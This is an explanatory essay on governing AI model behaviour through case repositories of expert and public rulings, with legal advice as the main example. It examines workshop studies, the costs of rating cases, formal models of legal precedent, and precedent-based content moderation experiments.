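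Finally, members of the public judge the cases. Each rater sees a case with five responses: a warning that the question may violate the chatbot's content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice without facts, a specific answer that names relevant laws, and a follow-up question, such as whether the games are meant for children. The rater scores each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the rater, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. Raters can also repair a case that makes no sense by editing it or having the model vary it again. Repaired cases go back for judging until the repository has enough judgments and repairs. Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when it had enough.

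### Who decides what

| Step | Who decides | What they decide | What the researchers carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed cases | Researchers | Which questions to start from | Collected 33 cases |
| Dimensions | Legal experts | Which facts could change the right response | Held workshops with 20 experts |
| Variants | GPT-4, with instructions from the researchers | How each fact varies and how the new case reads | Built the method and published examples |
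| Ratings and repairs | Members of the public | Which responses are acceptable and which cases need fixing | Designed the tasks but reported no results |

The 2023 paper contains cases and dimensions, but no public rulings. According to Caputo, nobody had used the approach to train or align a model by the spring of 2024.

The order of the steps gives the experts a lot of influence over the public. If no lawyer had mentioned minors, GPT-4 would have had no instruction to vary the players' ages, and the raters would probably never have said whether age should matter. A rater can choose a different dimension during a repair, but that task exists to fix bad cases, and few people are likely to use it to change which dimensions are considered. Raters are also limited to the five responses the researchers chose, so someone who wants the model to give a specific answer and then ask a question can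 only score the two separately.

The process is also unusual in that only the experts deliberate, mainly about what matters in a case. Members of the public each work alone to give the ratings that would serve as rulings. A repository built this way would therefore contain individual opinions on questions that experts had deliberated on, which is quite different from the judgment of a minipublic.

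### What the lawyers agreed on

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues analyzed the expert discussions in detail. They report seven workshops and seven types of response, while the earlier paper reports six workshops and five types. Each expert received 20 of the 33 cases, picked two to four, and spent 10 to 15 minutes alone choosing suitable responses and noting their reasons. The group then talked for about half an hour.

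Twenty experts with two to four cases each produced between 40 and 80 judgments, or about one to two and a half for each of the 33 seed cases. Since the experts picked freely, some seed cases may have had none. This was a good way to collect considerations, but it produced far too few judgments to settle all 33 cases.

The discussions yielded 25 dimensions in four groups. One group covers the user, including their location, legal knowledge and ability to act on the advice. Another covers the question, including the area of law and what the user stands to lose. The other two cover the AI model's abilities and the effects of its answer on the user and other people.

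The experts agreed much less on what the model should do. No one chose the content warning, and few wanted the model to recommend actions. Most choices were for responses between these two, which gave information without a verdict on the user's case. By this standard, a model may explain that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but shouldn't tell a particular user whether falling asleep drunk in a parked car counts as drunk driving. One participant thought that even helping users narrow down the relevant facts would start to make the AI their lawyer.

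Experts who used AI more often were significantly more open to tailored, detailed answers. Cheong and colleagues recruited the experts through mailing lists and personal contacts, so a group with different AI habits might have set different limits. They also acknowledge that their list doesn't explain how each dimension changes the right response. Knowing that location matters helps someone choose which variants to write, but it doesn't establish how a model's answer should differ for a user in Texas.

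One group of dimensions doesn't fit the plan for generating variants. The experts worried about whether the model gets the law right and whether a court could obtain the conversation, but GPT-4 can't vary these facts by rewriting a user's question because they don't appear in it. They also change over time. If raters prefer a refusal because current models invent court cases, the reason for their ruling disappears once models stop doing so, even though the text of the stored case stays the same.

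Other facts matter to the answer, but users rarely mention them. The University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, the project's account of the workshops, describes an expert's example of a drunk-driving charge against someone with DACA status, which protects some immigrants who came to the United States as children from deportation. A conviction could lead to deportation, so the person might need a completely different plea bargain. But no one would expect a chatbot to ask every user with a drunk-driving charge about DACA. A repository could include a variant of the case with this fact, but it would help only users who thought to mention their status.

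### The cost of 528 cases

If every seed had five dimensions, as the game company does, and GPT-4 wrote three variants along each, the 33 seeds would produce 33 × 5 × 3 = 495 new cases, or 528 with the seeds included. GPT-4 can write these very cheaply, but judging them is expensive because each rater gives 15 scores per case (three for each of five responses). With ten raters per case, all 528 cases would require 79,200 scores.

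The legal experts spent 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on each case they picked. At five minutes per case, judging all 528 cases once takes 44 hours. The table compares an assumed wage of $15 an hour for members of the public with the $100 that Cheong and colleagues paid each expert for about an hour. The margin of error is calculated for an evenly divided public and a random sample of raters.

| Raters per case | Hours | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour | Margin of error |
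|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | $6,600 | $44,000 | 31 points |
| 30 | 1,320 | $19,800 | $132,000 | 18 points |
| 100 | 4,400 | $66,000 | $440,000 | 10 points |

A large AI company could easily afford any of these, but the price is low because nobody deliberates. At the pace of Meta's 2023 forum, about 25 minutes per item, a panel would need 220 hours to discuss all 528 cases, or five and a half 40-hour sittings.

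These figures also leave out repairs. Any change to a case can make its earlier scores irrelevant, so a repaired case needs a new set of raters.

### Near a seed and far from one

The variants do reach the situations closest to each seed, those that differ from it in a single fact. They can also help identify which features matter. If raters score the responses to all three ad-provider variants alike, the ad providers' practices probably make little difference to that question, and one ruling can cover all three. If the scores differ, the panel has found a fact that the model must look for.

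But some facts matter only in combination. Suppose the ad providers collect data and the players are under 13. American law requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from children that young. Raters might therefore accept general advice when only one of these facts is present but insist on a specific warning when both are. The process varies one dimension at a time, so no variant contains both facts unless the seed already had one of them or a rater adds it.

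If a case can leave each of the five dimensions open or give it one of three values, each seed has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible versions. The seed and its 15 variants make up 16 of these, or 1.6%. Adding every combination of two facts would take another 90 cases per seed, or 2,970 in all, and ten raters per case would need 2,475 hours to judge them. Most of these combinations probably wouldn't need their own ruling, but ratings of single changes can't show which ones do.

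Kinds of request that have no seed are even harder to cover. The 33 seeds include questions about family law, criminal procedure, housing and employment. Changing the game company's ad providers can't produce a question about child custody, and none of the 495 variants would help with the user who wants a paragraph promising a board a 50% saving. Each new field needs its own seeds and experts. Feng and colleagues planned to move on to medicine and mental health, and to add new requests that had no close precedent in the repository. Adding those requests would fill gaps in the repository, but only after a model had already answered them without a close precedent.

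### Rules that people test on cases

Later tools, many by the same researchers, keep fewer cases and use them to write and test rules. The closest to a working repository is PolicyCraft, which Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried out in two university classes. The students were deciding how they could use AI in their coursework, so they judged people's behavior, not a model's. Anyone can add a case and vote on whether to allow it, with reasons. Users separately mark whether a draft rule would allow the case. If the rule's result differs from the majority vote, an alert suggests revising the rule. No one can edit a case after it is posted, so each vote still applies to the facts the voter saw.

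Over three days, the 32 students with the full system wrote 30 rules, 22 of which (73%) won majority support. The 36 students in the comparison groups, who used a version without the case features, wrote 50 rules, 14 of which (28%) won majority support. The gap in percentages makes the benefit look larger than it was, because the comparison groups wrote more rules that failed. In the smaller class, the two groups had eight and seven supported rules. Only the full system included AI assistants for drafting rules and inventing cases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the assistants. Students from outside the classes rated the two sets of rules about equally. One instructor found the rules from the full system more nuanced but repetitive, and both instructors wanted students to have more help combining and generalizing their rules.

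Botender, a tool for designing chatbots in online communities, bases its cases on weaknesses in the instructions that users have written for their bot, whereas the 2023 process varied a fact that experts named (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, *Botender*, 2025). One AI model picks out a phrase that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unintended effects on the community. For example, people disagree about what "inappropriate language" includes. Another model writes a message to expose the problem, the bot replies, and a third model checks whether the result illustrates the weakness. Participants in an online experiment found these cases better than ordinary test cases at revealing possible improvements and more likely to bring out disagreements.

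The researchers then ran Botender for five days on six servers of the chat platform Discord. Members voted on the bot's replies and could save cases, which Botender reran whenever someone tested a change to the instructions. A collection used this way doesn't have to cover every situation, because even 20 saved cases can show that a new wording has undone something the community had already settled. They can't show that the bot will behave well in situations they don't cover.

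*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reused the legal seed cases. It introduced a shared editor, also called PolicyPad, in which experts write rules for a model and immediately see how it responds under them. The researchers developed the editor after watching nine mental health experts work on rules with OpenAI in 19 workshops over 15 weeks. Those experts could not see how a model would respond to the rules they wrote. The researchers then tested PolicyPad with 22 mental health and legal experts in eight small groups. Each group had 25 minutes to write rules with PolicyPad, starting from five example conversations, and another 25 minutes with a simpler editor.

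Of the rules the groups wrote with PolicyPad, 40 (51.9%) were new, compared with ten (18.2%) of those they wrote with the simpler editor. A rule counted as new if it added something to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents and the principles from the earlier legal workshops. One legal group wanted the model to answer questions about what users can do, but refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Another wanted the model to find out which jurisdiction applies before giving a full answer. The new rules weren't necessarily better, since experts who rated another group's work found the rules from both editors about equally important. The researchers also warn that their examples may not cover the range of problems experts meet, and that different examples could have led the groups to different rules.

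The legal groups disagreed about whether a model should suggest actions to users. Few of the experts in 2023 had favored this. AI companies have meanwhile moved toward models that give more advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models released since 2023 and describes a shift from early models that avoided legal advice to popular newer ones that refuse less. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots failed to draw out relevant facts and sometimes gave dangerous advice.

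Many of the experts in 2023 wanted models to ask follow-up questions for this reason. But each of the 33 seed cases is a single opening message. If a panel ruled that the model should ask the game company's owner whether children play, the owner's reply would create a situation the panel had not ruled on.

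## What past rulings settle about a new case

Courts face this problem with every new dispute. A judge in a common-law country such as England or the United States must work out which earlier decisions determine the outcome, though none of them is quite like the case at hand. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers have built formal models of this practice, which make it possible to count how many new situations a single ruling settles.

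A past ruling can settle a new case only if it is a binding precedent for that case. If it is merely analogous, it can help someone predict the answer. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* points out that people usually draw an analogy to help them make the best decision now, whereas a binding precedent applies even if the judge disagrees with it. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond draws a similar distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. A precedent binds only in later cases that are the same in all relevant respects, while an analogy can apply to cases that differ. For instance, if the law lets people consent to a tattoo, that is an argument for letting them consent to a decorative branding, but a judge may weigh the analogy against other reasons and reject it.

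### Cases as sets of factors

No two cases are the same in every respect, so a model of precedent needs a way to leave out the differences that don't matter. The usual way is to describe each case by its factors, the features that count for or against a given response. This approach goes back to HYPO, a program Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s for trade secret cases. HYPO finds earlier cases that share factors with the new one and constructs arguments for both sides, but it doesn't decide which side should win.

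HYPO's successor, CATO, has 13 factors that favor the plaintiff and 13 that favor the defendant, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). These models represent a case only by its factors and its outcome. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) gives the Yokana case as an example. The only factor favoring the plaintiff was that a former employee had brought product information to the defendant. Two factors favored the defendant, because the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders and competitors could work it out from the product. The defendant won.

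A panel's rulings on an AI model can take the same form. Suppose users ask how to open a lock without the key, and six factors matter:

| Favors answering | Favors refusing |
|---|---|
| p1: Books and videos already explain the method | c1: The user wants step-by-step instructions |
| p2: The user says the lock is theirs | c2: The user wants to leave no mark on the lock |
| p3: Someone behind the door may be in danger | c3: Someone behind the door has told the user to keep out |

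Each of the six factors is present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 situations. The panel first considers a tenant who has lost a key. The tenant says the lock is theirs, many videos show the method, and the tenant wants full instructions for opening the lock without scratching it. So p1, p2, c1 and c2 are present, and the panel rules that the model should answer.

### How far an outcome reaches

The philosopher John Horty introduced two models of what a past ruling settles about a new case. The simpler one, the result model, uses only the facts and outcome of the past case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that this model captures *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a past case determines the outcome of a new one if every difference between them leaves the new case at least as strong for the side that won the past case.

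The case for answering a new lock request is at least as strong as it was for the tenant's request if p1 and p2 are still present and c3 is still absent. The other three factors can vary, because adding p3 or removing c1 or c2 only strengthens the case for answering. The ruling therefore settles 2³ = 8 of the 64 situations.

In general, a ruling settles a new situation when every winning factor that was present is still present and every opposing factor that was absent is still absent. Each factor that must stay the same halves the number of situations that qualify. If *w* winning factors were present and *a* opposing factors were absent, the ruling settles 2^−(*w*+*a*) of all situations. For the tenant, that is 2^−(2+1), or one eighth.

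So a ruling settles fewer cases when its own case has more factors in favor of the outcome, because a later case may lack one of them. It settles more when its case has more factors against the outcome. If the panel had ruled for answering in a case with all three opposing factors and only p1 in favor, that ruling would have settled half of the 64 situations. A ruling for answering with all three favorable factors and no opposing ones would settle only the case itself. Under this model, an easy case is therefore a poor use of a panel's time, even if everyone agrees on it.

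A real decision can settle very few of the possible combinations of factors. Yokana had two winning factors, and 12 of CATO's 13 plaintiff factors were absent, so it settles only the combinations that include those two and exclude those 12, or one in 16,384. For an AI model with 20 relevant features, ten on each side, a ruling on a situation with five features present on each side would settle 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible situations. Covering them all would take at least 1,024 such rulings, or 13 sittings of a panel that makes 80 rulings each time, compared with about 13,000 sittings to rule on every combination separately.

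### What a stated reason adds

A panel's rulings can settle more about new cases if the panel explains them. In Horty's other model, the reason model, each ruling comes with a reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines the reason as the subset of the winning side's factors that the judge considers sufficient to support the outcome, given all the opposing factors in the case. The result model is the special case in which the reason contains all of the winning side's factors.

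Suppose the panel says the model should answer the tenant because the method is already public. Its reason is p1 alone, and the ruling establishes that p1 outweighs c1 and c2 together. If a later panel refused a request in which p1 and c1 were present, it would put c1 above p1 and contradict the first ruling. It could still refuse if c3 were present, because nobody has compared p1 with c3. The ruling settles all 16 situations in which p1 is present and c3 is absent.

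Next, the panel considers someone who says the lock is theirs (p2), but the person inside has told them to keep out (c3). No other factors are present, and the panel rules for refusing. The ruling applies whenever c3 is present and both p1 and p3 are absent, which covers 8 more situations. The two models give the same answer because c3 is the only factor that favors refusing, so it must be the reason for the ruling.

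| | Result model | Reason model (p1 as the first reason) |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling: answer | 8 | 16 |
| Second ruling: refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Both, out of 64 situations | 16 (25%) | 24 (37.5%) |
| Both, out of 49 with factors on each side | 10 (20%) | 16 (33%) |

The last row leaves out situations in which all the factors point the same way, since nobody needs a panel for those.

A short stated reason settles more cases than the outcome alone, but it can be wrong about the additional ones. The eight extra situations here are the ones in which the user doesn't say whose lock it is. In one of them, the user also wants step-by-step instructions and wants to leave no mark, which suggests a burglar more than a tenant. The panel may never have considered that user, but a model that follows the panel's reason has to answer.

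A panel's members may also agree on a ruling without sharing a reason for it. Of 100 members who all want the model to answer the tenant, 45 might think p1 is enough, 35 might think p2 is enough, and 20 might require both. Lamond mentions that courts have the same difficulty when the judges in a majority disagree about why a side should win. The organizers could safely record only the combination of p1 and p2, which again limits the ruling to eight situations. A Deliberative Poll that averages ratings wouldn't record any reason.

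### Counting by use

All these shares are correct only if every combination of factors is equally common, which would mean that someone behind the door has told the user to keep out in half of lock requests. Suppose instead that the method is public in 90% of requests, the user claims the lock in 80%, someone may be in danger in 5%, and someone has told the user to keep out in 2%. If the factors are independent, the first ruling settles 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.98, or about 71%, of requests under the result model and 88% under the reason model.

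The second ruling does much worse because it applies only if the method isn't public and nobody is in danger. It settles 9.5% of the requests in which someone has told the user to keep out, and a wrong answer to these requests could get somebody hurt. The panel happened to consider an obscure lock. If it had refused the same user when the method was public, p1 would have been among the factors that the refusal outweighed, and the ruling would have settled 95% of those requests. A small change in the case that organizers give a panel can therefore change the number of requests the ruling settles tenfold.

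### Rulings that contradict each other

A new ruling can unsettle answers that earlier rulings had settled. Suppose another panel decides that the model should refuse a request with p1, p2, p3 and c1 present. This request has more in favor of answering and less against it than the tenant's request, so the two rulings conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a similar pair of trade-secret cases that require opposite outcomes in a third case. The new refusal would apply to every situation with c1 present, so the model would have to both answer and refuse in four of the eight situations that the tenant's ruling settled.

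Small panels will produce such conflicts by chance. Suppose 60% of the public would answer the first request and 65% would answer the stronger one. A random group of ten will have a majority for answering the first about 63% of the time, and a second random group of ten will have a majority for refusing the stronger one about 9.5% of the time. Both will happen in roughly 6% of such pairs, and a large collection of rulings contains many pairs. With 100 people in each group, both will happen in fewer than one in a thousand.

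Higher courts' decisions bind lower courts, and some courts can overrule an earlier decision, which takes away its binding force. A case repository has no such hierarchy unless its organizers create one, for example by letting a large panel overrule a small one.

### Whether the factors are right

The counts depend on a list of factors that someone had to draw up, and that list can fail in several ways.

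Someone also has to decide which factors a case contains. CATO's factors stand for typical patterns of facts with legal significance, and recognizing a pattern takes judgment. Whether someone behind a door "may be in danger" is as open to interpretation as whether roller skates are vehicles. A factor can also be more or less general. In Lamond's example, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and a court held the manufacturer liable. The product can be described as a beverage, an article for human use, or a thing that could cause injury if negligently made. The broader the description, the more later cases the decision governs. Similarly, "books and videos explain the method" is narrower than "the information is easy to find", and the panel may not have chosen between the two.

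The models also depend on each factor always counting in the same direction. A wish to leave no mark counts against answering because burglars have it, but a tenant worried about a deposit has it too, and there it makes the story more believable. If so, a request without c2 is weaker than the tenant's, not stronger, and four of the eight situations no longer follow from the ruling. CATO has separate factors for a plaintiff who took security measures and one who took none, so an absence can matter as much as a presence. In the lock example, an absence has no factor of its own and matters only because the corresponding factor is missing.

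Finally, the list may be incomplete. Suppose the panel later realizes that it matters whether the user has asked how to disable an alarm. This doubles the number of situations to 128, but the tenant's ruling still settles only eight of them, because the tenant hadn't asked about alarms. Each new reason to refuse halves the share of situations that a past ruling for answering settles, if the earlier case lacked that reason. A new reason to answer, such as the user being a locksmith, leaves that share unchanged but halves the share that a past refusal settles, if the earlier case lacked it. Since people keep finding new ways to misuse AI models, the share settled by past permissions will probably shrink faster than the share settled by past refusals.

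### Distinguishing

Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters. In Lamond's example, a trustee wrongly gives away property, and a court orders the recipient to return it because they paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep the property and rule that the first decision doesn't apply to recipients who have relied on the gift to their disadvantage.

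Lamond describes two formal limits on how a later court can narrow an earlier ruling. The court must keep the earlier ruling's conditions when it adds its own, and the narrower ruling must still support the result of the earlier case. In the lock example, the first ruling amounts to "answer if the method is public". A later panel can narrow this to "answer if the method is public, unless someone behind the door has told the user to keep out". It can't add "unless the user wants step-by-step instructions", because the tenant in the first case wanted them and got an answer.

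In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proves that the reason model is equivalent to an apparently different model of precedent, in which later courts modify earlier rules within limits like these. He argues that courts are best seen as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons in response to particular circumstances, rather than as making and amending rules. This seems a good description of what a series of panels could do, since each panel would have to rank only the few ideas that conflict in its case, not all 95 in a constitution. In *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy* (2014), Rigoni says that such accounts explain why courts distinguish cases at all, which theories of precedent as strict rules leave out.

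But if any new fact is enough to distinguish a case, a decision-maker can escape almost any precedent. A later court that dislikes the trust decision could point out that the new property is land and limit the precedent to jewelry. Precedents would then have "very little binding force indeed", as Lamond puts it. The danger looks severe when measured with CATO's factors. A ruling for the defendant with one plaintiff factor present leaves 12 other plaintiff factors that a later plaintiff could use to distinguish it. If each were present in half of new cases, only one case in 4,096 would have none of them. If each were present in a more realistic 5%, 54% of new cases would have none, and the precedent would hold in those that met its other conditions.

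Lamond argues that courts must treat the earlier decision as correct. They may distinguish it only if the new fact makes a stronger case against the earlier result than the original facts did. A court could treat land differently from jewelry, for example, only if land raised some special problem that jewelry doesn't. This rules out arbitrary distinctions, but someone must judge how much a difference matters. Lamond notes that the legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons.

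When an AI model applies a panel's rulings, it matters a great deal who may make exceptions to them. Even the lowest court may distinguish a decision of the highest one, and the model is like a low court with billions of cases. If it may distinguish freely, the panel's rulings constrain it very little. Developers could be stricter than the common law. Lamond discusses two restrictions that courts don't observe: a presumption against distinguishing, and a rule that a later court may make only the exceptions the earlier one would have made. A developer could impose either, or let the model follow rulings but leave all exceptions to people. The last option would be slow because many requests would need human judgment, but the panel would at least know about the exceptions.

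How strictly a model should follow past rulings also depends on the reason for following them. Lamond finds that equal treatment justifies following an earlier decision when several outcomes were acceptable, since two people in the same position should then get the same answer. Equal treatment doesn't justify repeating a mistake, but predictability sometimes does, because people can plan around a rule even if it isn't the best one. Many questions about AI behavior have more than one acceptable answer, so the argument from equal treatment has some force there.

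### Whether cases can do without principles

Suppose a parent asks how to open a bathroom door that their teenager has locked. The teenager told them to go away and now sounds faint. The parent owns the lock, and the way to open it is public knowledge. The ruling on the tenant doesn't apply because here someone has told the user to keep out, and the refusal doesn't apply because the teenager may be in danger. None of the panel's rulings settles how the model should answer, and the parent needs an answer immediately.

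Caputo applies to AI a dispute in legal theory about how to get from past rulings to a new case. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on one side, thinks judges mostly extend the law by comparing cases. He uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on an outcome and a narrow explanation for it without sharing a deeper theory. In the Tanner Lectures, he suggests that such agreements are important in democratic discussion as well as in law.

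But such agreements limit how far a ruling reaches. If the members agree only on the outcome for the tenant, the result model applies and they settle eight situations. If they also agree on a narrow explanation, such as that the method is public, they settle 16. The deeper disagreement they set aside would come up again in the other situations.

Sunstein accepts that people need some idea of which similarities matter when they compare cases, since any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways. Lamond observes that knives are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. Alexander (1996), in *Bad Beginnings*, complains that Sunstein's account is "quite spare and conclusory" on this point, and that in it people somehow just grasp which cases are the same. As Caputo presents it, Sunstein replies that general principles restrain a judge no better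 than comparing cases does. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that allowed states to sterilize people against their will, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned from the public welfare and, in Sunstein's view, didn't test that principle against other cases. In later work, Sunstein concedes that some theory is necessary.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a judge needs the theory from the start. His ideal judge proposes several principles that might explain the past decisions, discards those that don't fit the most important ones, and chooses the remaining principle that shows the law in its best moral light. A past case has influence beyond its own facts only through such a justification. Dworkin called this influence "gravitational force", and Lamond (2006) explains in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* that an earlier case lacks it if a court finds no convincing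 rationale for the case.

The parent's request shows why fit alone isn't enough. Under one principle, a model shouldn't help anyone through a door against the wishes of the person behind it. Under another, it should give whatever answer leaves people safest. Both principles fit the two rulings, since nobody objected to the tenant's entry, and forcing a way in on someone who has refused it is dangerous. But the model would refuse the parent under the first principle and help under the second. Dworkin's judge would ask which principle is morally better, and most people would surely choose safety here. But that choice comes from the judge's own moral view, not from the rulings. If an AI model makes the choice, the panel loses control of the answer, just as it does when it votes for a word like "fair". Mistaken rulings make this worse, because a principle that fits them repeats the mistake.

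Caputo wants to combine the two views. Participants would choose principles, then judge cases generated by an AI model to test what those principles mean. If people who started from different principles agreed on a case, the organizers would record an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo would also take the choice of which features to vary away from experts and have an AI model vary the cases more widely, so that somebody is more likely to think of the teenager behind the door. But Caputo warns that if a model has to learn from examples alone which differences matter, the collection may need to cover nearly every possible situation. Somebody still has to choose a short list of features to vary, whether that is the experts, the participants or the AI model that writes the cases.

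## Finding and applying precedents in practice

The formal models of precedent need a list of factors and a record of which ones each case contains. Most organizations that make many decisions have neither. The moderators of an online forum, for example, may have only the comments and a note of which ones they removed. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that works from the text alone. Chen and Zhang tested it on social media comments and posts, not on an AI model's replies. A developer could apply it to a collection of panel rulings, with users' requests in place of comments.

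### From a comment to a decision

First, a language model turns each past case and the new case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The system then retrieves the *k* past cases most similar to the new one. The size of this retrieval window, *k*, was 15 in the main experiment.

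Next, a person or a language model acts as judge and marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to those of the new case to support the same decision. Marking it as not applicable amounts to distinguishing it, although the judge doesn't have to explain the difference. Finally, the most common decision among the precedents becomes the decision in the new case, and the most similar precedent breaks any tie.

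One comment in the study invites readers to join the Discord chat server of a Roblox game based on *Hunter x Hunter*, a Japanese comic. With a window of five, a moderator might decide it as follows (the past comments are invented):

| Similarity rank | Past comment | Past decision | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praise for another *Hunter x Hunter* game | Kept | Not applicable |
| 2 | Invitation to another game's Discord server | Removed | Precedent |
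| 3 | Question about publishing a Roblox game | Kept | Not applicable |
| 4 | Developer's advertisement for a new game | Removed | Precedent |
| 5 | Discord link in reply to a user who asked for one | Kept | Precedent |

The system removes the invitation because two of the three precedents support removing it. If it counted all five cases, it would keep the invitation, three to two.

These precedents are binding because their vote determines the decision. The judge still has plenty of freedom, since one who wants to keep the invitation can mark only the fifth comment as a precedent. A language model could do the same, because its prompt included each past comment and the decision on it.

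When the judge rejects every retrieved case, the method still answers, by copying the most similar one. Here, that is the praise for another game, and the method keeps the invitation. This would be a poor default for panel rulings, because a request with no applicable precedent is part of the coverage gap, and the panel would probably want to hear about it.

### Precedents against written guidelines

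Chen and Zhang took comments from the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict). The judge had to keep or remove each comment, and the correct answer was what the moderators had done. In a second task, the judge rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating, rounded to a whole number, from either people who had seen toxic posts but never been targeted or people who had also been targeted.

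The 35 Reddit participants used the communities in question, and the 60 toxicity raters came from Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each person judged ten cases using either 15 retrieved cases or written guidelines. The guidelines were the community's published rules or, for toxicity, the instructions for the original raters. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo also did both tasks, with retrieved cases and with guidelines.

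| Group | Gain for people (points) | *p* | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 | 0.010 | 23.6 | 0.004 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 | 0.019 | 20.8 | 0.006 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 0.045 | 23.9 | 0.011 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 0.029 | 32.9 | 0.006 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 0.721 | 10.6 | 0.229 |

Precedents made decisions significantly more accurate than guidelines in four of the five groups, for people and for the model. But the human participants judged only ten different comments from r/Coronavirus and 20 from r/Games. With the planned three people per comment, a gain of 23.3 percentage points is seven judgments out of 30. A strict correction for running five tests would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.01. Three of the gains for GPT-4 Turbo would remain significant, while the most significant gain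 for people would be right at the threshold.

Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole is an exception because its moderators are lenient. The moderators tend to keep doubtful comments, such as ones about stories that may be made up. Precedents help most where written rules leave people unsure, so they may add little if the moderators allow nearly all such comments. Chen and Zhang didn't have enough data to test this.

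The gains also depend on how good the guidelines are. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky to compare written rules with past decisions. The models were given up to 3,000 words of policy, including detailed criteria for each type of violation. On a random sample of posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of past decisions. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were violations with the share of violations that the model caught. With Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, past decisions cost about three times as much to use as the policy, because every prompt had to include dozens of old posts with their images. A community's short list of rules is probably easier to improve on than a policy this detailed.

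### Binding precedents and mere examples

After marking the precedents, Chen and Zhang's participants also made their own decisions, which didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In r/AmItheAsshole, these free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those of people who used guidelines (*p* = 0.020), but in the other four groups they were not significantly more accurate. So in most groups, participants seem to have recognized the relevant past cases but then decided differently, usually less accurately.

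Accuracy here means agreement with earlier decisions, though, which gives a binding vote of earlier decisions a built-in advantage. A participant who thought the moderators had been too strict could only lose accuracy by acting on that view. This kind of accuracy is the right goal for a developer who wants to carry out a panel's judgment, but it doesn't show that the binding decisions were better in any other sense.

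Chen and Zhang could not test free decisions with GPT-4 Turbo because the retrieved cases didn't fit into a single prompt. Later studies have given models past cases as examples, with mixed results. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports that similar examples helped only one of four models, GPT-4o, detect toxic posts better, and that it needed at least three examples.

Examples can even push a model away from the decisions they record. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a company's written policy, a customer's request for a refund or similar benefit, and three past cases. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and wrote the past cases as near-copies of each request with a few facts changed. This table shows how often DeepSeek approved the request:

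| Recorded decisions on the three past cases | Past cases whose facts favor approval | Past cases whose facts favor denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time. Three correctly approved precedents therefore lowered the approval rate by 11 points. Under Chen and Zhang's method, the same three cases would have forced an approval if the judge had accepted them.

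The recorded decisions made the model more likely to decide the same way, but the facts of those cases had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that a request looks weaker next to clear approvals. If a store guarantees refunds for games played less than two hours, three hours of play looks long beside another customer's 40 minutes. The facts had about as strong an effect on requests that human annotators would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3), so real defects in the requests don't fully explain it.

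### What the retrieval window contains

A larger window gives the judge more cases to choose from but takes more work. The language-model version makes a separate call for each retrieved case, or 15 calls per decision. At ChatGPT's minimum of 2,000 messages a second, that would be 30,000 calls a second.

Chen and Zhang estimated accuracy for windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 cases by leaving out the less similar cases. Accuracy never differed significantly between neighboring sizes. It seemed to level off at three to five cases for r/Coronavirus and for the raters who had not been targets, but was still improving at ten for r/Games. Results from very small windows were unpredictable, since a single irrelevant case could change them. A developer can't find the right size for a new subject without already knowing the correct answers, so Chen and Zhang advise against very small windows.

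They also calculated the accuracy of an "oracle", an imaginary judge who always picks the best precedents in the window. The oracle is right whenever at least one retrieved case has the correct decision. If it is wrong, no selection from the window could have produced the correct answer, so the new case is in that window's coverage gap. The oracle's accuracy was often below 100% with small windows and reached 100% more consistently as the windows grew.

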